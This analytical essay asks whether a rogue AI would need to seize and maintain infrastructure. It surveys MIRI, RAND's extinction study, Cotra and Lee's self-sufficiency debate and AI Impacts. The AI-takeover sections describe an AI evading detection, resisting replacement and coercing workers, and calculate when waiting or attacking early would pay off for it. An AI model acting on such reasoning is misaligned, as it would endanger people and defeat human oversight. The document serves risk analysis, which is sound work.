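The PHP case also exposes a weakness in the model, which treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. According to Ferreira, a small team of PHP maintainers had known about one of these flaws for two years. After they fixed it, each server's owner still had to install the update, and many servers were running outdated versions. AI can find a flaw in minutes and may be able to write the fix, but it can do little to protect servers that nobody remembers to update.

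A different approach is to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, rather than search for them one by one. On October 22, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs in them. Such proofs used to be so laborious that the one for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

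A proof covers only the property it states. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't protect against a stolen password. And 123 libraries are a tiny fraction of the software in use. Still, these proofs are probably the most encouraging development for defenders, because they protect against flaws that no one has discovered yet.

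So far, defenders seem able to fix flaws in maintained software before attackers exploit them, though sometimes with only a few days to spare. They will probably keep failing to do this for abandoned software, and AI makes that more dangerous by letting more people exploit old flaws. The risk is tolerable when the neglected machines run hobby websites, but much worse when they run a town's water supply.

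### Broken machines and exposed secrets

Gartzke's description of cyberattacks as delay bombs fits attacks on data that the victim can restore from a backup, but it fits less well when an attack damages equipment. In 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator in a test using only computer commands. Replacing a large transformer can take more than a year, and a utility that lost dozens at once might have no spares. The resulting outages could also kill hospital patients. Slayton's analysis suggests that such attacks would be expensive, but it doesn't suggest that their effects would be brief.

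Exposed secrets can't be made secret again. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background files on 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The government could repair its network but couldn't replace anyone's fingerprints, and the hackers didn't need to keep control of the network once they had copied the files.

The discovery that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 also puts secrets at risk. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company found weaknesses in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than the code, so users will have to move to a different kind of encryption. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They say the newer US standards,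 designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries of encryption flaws "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but that a joint statement by the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be true if an attack were possible but too difficult to use against ordinary people.

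The two companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, it would suggest that AI tools tend to make the same discoveries. That overlap helps defenders when they can fix a flaw quickly, but here the fix will take many months, and another laboratory might make the same discovery in the meantime. Changing the encryption also does not protect messages that have already been intercepted and stored. If the old encryption fails, whoever has them can read them years later without breaking into the network again.

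## Whether a rogue AI would have to take and hold anything

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against people's interests and outside their control. Unlike a spy, who can leave a network for good after copying a secret, it cannot leave the world's computers, because it runs on them. People own, power and repair those computers. Whether a rogue AI would have to take them over and keep them depends on what it wants.

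### Destruction, control, or one for the sake of the other

An AI that wants only destruction may, like Brodie's attacker, need just enough strength to reach its target and none afterward. An AI that wants control is a conqueror, because it has to take and keep the power stations, factories and data centers, and perhaps the governments, and run them without anyone being able to stop it. An AI might also kill people in order to gain control. Its attack would only have to destroy, but it would then have to keep control and depend on whatever survived.

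Most warnings about AI takeover concern control, whether or not they predict that everyone dies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the danger for two decades, explains why in *The Problem*. An AI pursuing almost any long-term goal will do better with more resources, more influence and nobody able to switch it off. MIRI compares such an AI to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because this helps it win, not because it hates them.

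MIRI gives three reasons why such an AI would wipe people out. It could use the matter and energy that people need to live, people might build a rival AI, and its industry might heat and pollute the planet until nothing biological could live there. Only the fear of a rival is a reason to kill people before taking control, because the other two concern what an AI might do with a planet it already runs.

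Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) makes a similar assumption about weaker systems. It argues that AIs no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity by coming to rival it in numbers and resources. Running that many AIs would take an enormous amount of hardware, so this argument is also about conquest.

Somebody in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual might build an AI that wanted destruction for its own sake, or training might produce one through an unlucky failure. Such an AI would need much less to succeed than one that wanted control, but it also seems less likely to arise, because many goals would lead an AI to seek control and few would lead it to seek only destruction.

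### Does every attacker have to defend?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued that new technology has seldom given attackers a lasting advantage. His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population that died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. That share swings widely but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Similarly, computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers taking over the internet, and reading a genome has become about a million times cheaper without any visible rise in biological attacks.

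Tabarrok tentatively suggests that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to defend what he has conquered, and a hacker has to keep his own computers secure. A technology that makes attack easier also makes each attacker more vulnerable, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Clausewitz's exhausted conqueror has the same problem when he has to stop and defend himself on hostile ground.

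O'Keefe (2024) replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that war deaths do not measure the offense-defense balance. The balance usually concerns two particular adversaries and a specific territory, so the world as a whole has none. Deaths may rise when attack is easy, because there are more wars, but also when defense is strong, because wars last longer, as the First World War did. O'Keefe suggested looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled less than 1 percent. This growth looks like the result of a long run of successful conquest, though better roads and tax collectors may explain as much of it as better weapons.

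O'Keefe also points out that the worst wars have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world in a year do not appear on the graph before 1600 but appear several times a century after that. A reader objected that older wars may have been just as destructive for the countries that fought them. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population but hardly affected the world total. This is a good objection to the claim that weapons have become more destructive, but it does not make an enemy who can reach the whole world any less dangerous.

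A stable average balance between offense and defense matters less if one side needs only a brief advantage. History has many examples of states that wiped out or permanently subjugated their neighbors. It didn't help the victims if their conquerors later had to defend themselves against someone else. O'Keefe adds that an attacker who expects its advantage to be brief has a reason to strike quickly.

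O'Keefe's most important argument is that an AI might not have to defend itself against its own weapons. A country at war has reason to fear a poison it invents, because its own people could breathe it in. An AI that made the air unbreathable would not endanger itself much, "if it no longer required human labor for upkeep." The argument depends almost entirely on that condition, because a plague that could not infect an AI could still infect every electrician who keeps it running.

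One commenter thought the comparison with human wars was misleading because the winner of a human war wants somewhere to live afterward. The commenter wrote that people can already make the planet unfit for civilization and have so far avoided it by persuading one another not to. O'Keefe replied that one would still want to know how well people could defend the command of nuclear weapons against an AI trying to seize it. Even an AI that wanted only destruction would therefore have to take something first, because it owns no missiles. The people who own them have spent decades making them hard to steal.

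### Trading advantages

In a 2017 thread on the LessWrong forum, one commenter claimed that defense is fundamentally harder than offense because a defender has to cover every direction while an attacker chooses one, and concluded that military AIs would favor offensive solutions. Another commenter replied with a long series of points, alternating between offense and defense. The table lists the main points and whom each would help in a conflict with a rogue AI.

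| Point from the thread | Helps in an ordinary war | If the AI wants only destruction | If the AI wants control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender has to cover every direction | Attacker | Helps the AI | Helps the AI until it has sites of its own to guard |
| The attacker needs long supply lines | Defender | Matters only until the attack is over | Keeps mattering as long as people supply power and chips |
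| The attacker can choose the moment, while the defender must always be ready | Attacker | Helps the AI | Helps the AI at the start |
| The defender can use mountains and power plants | Defender | Helps people hide | Helps people first, and the AI once it holds the power plants |
| Targets need constant upkeep | Attacker | Helps the AI | Hurts the AI once it has to run them |
| Neutral parties may join the victim | Defender | Helps people, since the AI threatens everyone | Helps people, unless the AI wins some of them over |
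| The attacker wants something useful left over | Defender | Does not apply | Protects power plants and factories, but not necessarily people |

The commenter who compiled the list still thought the other commenter was more likely right than wrong, but had no confidence in either answer. That uncertainty is reasonable, since the list assigns no weights to its items. Upkeep is the most interesting item because whether it helps or hurts the attacker depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who only wants to break things benefits because things also wear out on their own, while an AI that takes over a power plant has to start repairing it.

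A third commenter objected that what AI is best at improving matters more than whether defense is harder than attack, and suggested that AI might be very good at spotting the early signs of an attack. Such warning would help most against an AI that has to spend years preparing.

### What keeps an AI running

AI Impacts, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's world would also destroy itself. It would need electricity from a grid with countless parts that break, and people make and install the replacements. Its chips would last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with a few key companies at each step, and much of the knowledge is known only to engineers who learned it on the job.

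The industries that support the chips depend on other industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that replacing human labor would take robots and chips, which require refined silicon, machine tools, many kinds of parts, energy, and roads and bridges for transport.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI models can do, suggests a test for when an AI no longer needs people. Cotra calls a set of AI systems and machines a self-sufficient AI population if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, etch chips, put up buildings and find new sources of power. Over the long run, they would also have to cope with shortages, pollution and geomagnetic storms.

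Whether AIs could survive without people depends on what equipment people have installed as well as on how clever the AIs are. An AI might know how to run a power plant but have no robots there to do it. Cotra therefore thinks that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would not survive either.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI would need people for some time and thought the interesting question was how long. Chips may not be the first thing to run out. Suppose an AI has a million chips but needs only 1,000 running at a time. If each chip lasts six years in use and the AI keeps the rest switched off as spares, it has 1,000 sets of chips that last six years each. Even if only one spare in a hundred still works when needed, the stock lasts about 60 years. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, 1,000 chips would need about a megawatt, which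 a modest solar farm with batteries could supply.

This is a much smaller goal than Cotra's, since the AI would only have to survive, not grow. But an AI with this goal wouldn't have to rebuild the whole chip industry at once, so the AI Impacts argument works better against an AI in a hurry to expand. Repair is the harder problem, because pumps, cables and batteries, and the robots meant to fix them, would fail long before the chips ran out.

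### Whether robots could do the repairs

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose AI models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (also November 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one robot was simulated and the other did a single kind of job.

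Repairs have many steps, so even rare failures add up. If a repair takes twenty steps and a robot gets each one right 96 percent of the time, it has a 44 percent chance (0.96^20) of completing all twenty. That rises to about 97 percent if it can retry each failed step once. A robot can retry after dropping a bolt, but not after cracking the last spare pump, so its chances depend most on how often a failed step breaks something. A success rate for packing car parts doesn't show how often that would happen.

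In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated how soon robots might be good enough for AI to do without people. Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, and in his experience machines in the physical world always take longer than people expect. In about 2020 he visited a company whose sidewalk robots already worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were not everywhere. He also thinks that human hands are far better than robotic ones and that robots cost too much to repair. A prototype may run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

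Cotra says that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that these are not yet very useful. She thinks they are held back mostly by their AI, which is improving quickly, rather than by their hardware. Companies also have a strong reason to automate chip making because they can't get enough chips. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he allows a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

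They also disagreed about unwritten knowledge. Lee thought it might take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. Cotra answered that companies would by then have trained AIs on much of that knowledge, because doing so is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

Lee's experience is good evidence about how slowly companies adopt robots when people remain cheaper, but weaker evidence about an AI that has no people left to hire and does not care about profit. But that AI would also have lost the factories' customers, suppliers and repair crews, so it would need enough good robots at the moment it attacked and couldn't wait for them to become cheap.

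### Waiting, and using people in the meantime

An AI that knows it needs people can keep them alive until it no longer needs them. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively. It would not have to build the robots itself, since people are already building them. RAND, a US research organization, warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. Clausewitz's invader could live at the enemy's expense for a while, but he still had to raise his own army.

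Waiting usually favors the defender, but it may favor a rogue AI, because people extend the AI's reach every year without meaning to. Waiting is also dangerous for the AI, because its developers may discover its plans or replace it with a newer model that has different goals.

Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of surviving without people if it attacks now, and a 60 percent chance if it attacks in five years. If its risk of being discovered or replaced is 30 percent each year, it has a 17 percent chance (0.7^5) of lasting five years. Waiting then gives it about a 10 percent chance of surviving without people, so it does better to wait. If the yearly risk is 50 percent, waiting gives it less than a 2 percent chance, so it does better to attack at once. Close supervision and frequent replacement can therefore push an AI into attacking too early. Such an attack would probably fail to secure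 the AI's survival, but it could still kill a great many people.

AI Impacts thinks that preparation would give an AI away. An AI that killed everyone without first testing whether it could run a power grid and make chips would be risking its future on skills it had never used. If it did test them, people would be much more likely to notice a secret chip factory than a secret intention. This argument is persuasive as long as people do those jobs themselves, but it weakens as companies hand the jobs over to AI, because the tests are then ordinary work and give nobody a reason for alarm.

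The AI could also force or persuade people to keep working. According to The Spectator, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. Cotra agrees that AIs could manipulate or coerce people, perhaps in secret, into making them self-sufficient, or could rule the world while still depending on people for physical work. Lee imagines workers with cameras and earpieces who follow an AI's instructions without needing to understand them, and thinks this might be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything.

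How hard this would be depends mostly on how many people the AI needs. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee thinks the number would stay high even with far better robots, because the last 1 percent of each job is spread across the world. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, somebody has to be there. An AI that ruled tens of millions of unwilling workers on every continent would have to guard them, feed them and put down strikes, which is what Clausewitz meant by occupation.

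A conspiracy of that size could not stay secret either. If each helper has a one-in-100,000 chance of raising the alarm, there is about a 1 percent chance that anyone in a group of 1,000 would raise it, while in a group of 20 million, about 200 people would. Cotra would like researchers to measure how many people AI depends on and to track the number as it falls. Once that number is in the hundreds or thousands, an AI could take over with the help of a small group, whether coerced or willing.

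Finally, an AI may not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that the usual argument for takeover assumes long-term goals, which an AI can pursue only if it survives. An AI without such goals has less reason to seek power or kill everyone, which weakens the usual argument. But as AI Impacts acknowledges, some people commit murder and then suicide, and an AI that wanted only destruction could do the same.

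### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 three RAND researchers published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Michael Vermeer, described their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of everyone as success.

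RAND thought some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The researchers thought an AI might in principle come close to killing 100 percent of people, but it would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the researchers could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk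 nor rule it out.

Ordinary global warming would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. RAND concluded that producing enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and said this might falsify its hypothesis. The researchers were unsure what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to run chemical plants on an enormous scale and hide their purpose from everyone who monitors the atmosphere.

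RAND found that an AI would need all of the following to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to avoid detection long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The last requirement arises because the AI would have to take further action against the survivors even after society had started to collapse. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" by then. So an AI that wants to kill everyone has to stay active for months or years rather than strike and leave. It has to send machines to islands, mountains and bunkers. Distance and rough ground protect the survivors there much as they protected Russia in 1812, and the AI's machines wear out as they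 advance.

RAND's conclusion is reassuring about extinction but not about catastrophe, because an AI that would settle for killing most people needs far less than one that wants to kill everyone. By RAND's definition, a disease that killed over eight billion people but spared 800,000 would not have caused extinction. RAND also considers combinations, such as a pandemic followed by nuclear strikes on the surviving towns, and notes that a small remaining population might not survive the next natural disaster.

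### Yudkowsky and Soares against RAND

MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads as president, puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments soon step in to stop the development of superintelligence. RAND and MIRI disagree partly about whether extinction requires intent. RAND says extinction is implausible unless somebody is seeking it, while MIRI expects it as a side effect, as when a builder destroys the weeds on a construction site without having anything against them.

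Both can be right, since RAND describes an attack on a functioning society, while the side effects MIRI describes would mostly come after the AI had won. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes the related point that once people have permanently lost control, the AI can take as long as it likes to kill everyone. It could order one part of the population to kill another, as governments have done in past genocides. This is a strong reply to RAND's doubts about reaching the last survivors, but it assumes that the AI has already conquered the world and can hold it.

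The larger disagreement is about what a rogue AI would be able to do. RAND examined three known threats. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, or nearly 200 years of thinking every week, and who would fight with technology nobody else had. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, because thinking faster doesn't make experiments run equally fast. It expects the AI to get around this by working with very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which can build and test things much more quickly than people can. Cotra also thinks such technology might make AI self-sufficient without humanoid robots, though Lee doubts the technology would come quickly.

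The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which a superintelligent AI tries many ways of gaining power before it releases a virus. In *One Extinction Scenario*, a supplement to the book, they say the story "isn't a prediction." A few specific details make any story unlikely, but they argue that many paths lead to the same outcome, so the outcome is easier to predict than the path.

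This reasoning holds only if the paths do not all depend on the same step. Suppose an AI has five independent ways to attack, each with a 20 percent chance of working. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. But if winning also requires the AI to keep itself running afterward without people, and it has a 50 percent chance of managing that, its overall chance falls to 34 percent. Twenty ways to attack would raise that only to 49 percent, and no number of them would help an AI that cannot keep running without people.

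Asterisk's *More Was Possible* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their book that there will be a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter, and that physical computing power will hardly matter to it because it can keep improving its own code. The second assumption affects how much the AI would have to hold, because an AI that could run on very little hardware would have little to guard or repair. Lawfare says the book leaves several questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity.

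Both sides' arguments concern AI more capable than the systems of 2026. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not make humanity lose control. They would first need to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted on their own in malicious ways. The skills the report lists would help an AI escape human control, but it would need other skills to survive without people.

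### Which of the defender's advantages come back, and when

| What the AI wants | Before the attack | During the attack | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only destruction | It has to seize weapons or laboratories unnoticed | Distance and ground protect isolated people | None, unless it has to hunt down survivors |
| Control, with people still alive | Few, if it can wait while people build robots | It has to occupy, guard its rear and face resistance | The same, until it is self-sufficient |
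| Control, by killing people first | It has to prepare its own supplies, which takes time and may give it away | Few, if the killing is quick | Distance from supplies, wear, and any surviving opponents |

An AI that wants only destruction meets most of its resistance before it attacks, because people control the missiles, laboratories and passwords it would need. The threat of retaliation does little to deter an AI that does not expect to outlive its attack. Once it has released a disease, it no longer has to hold anything, and people have to rely on containing the epidemic. If it attacks with code, people can repair much of the damage, as long as the repair crews and their suppliers are alive.

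An AI that wants control over living people faces nearly everything on Clausewitz's lists. It controls only the sites where it has robots or obedient workers, so every new mine and power line ties some of them down. The inhabitants also know things it does not. Clausewitz valued the small facts that local people tell a friendly army, and a technician who knows which setting keeps a chip-making machine from jamming can likewise share that knowledge or withhold it. The inhabitants' advantages shrink as robots replace workers, and a self-sufficient AI would not face most of them.

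Killing people first would remove the workers along with the resistance. The AI might then be stronger than all the survivors combined but unable to keep itself running, which would be an unusual kind of culminating point. Clausewitz's starving invader could usually have fed himself if no army had opposed him, but an AI with too few robots could fail even with no enemy left, because cooling systems can break down without being attacked. Any survivors would know where the large data centers are, and a few people with tools could cut the power lines to an unguarded one.

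Whether an AI can maintain itself before it attacks therefore matters more than which weapon it uses. If it kills people before then, it risks running out of spare parts. It can avoid that risk by first gaining control of its power, chips and repairs. It would then be the defender, needing only to hold sites it had had years to prepare, while people would have to capture or destroy them.
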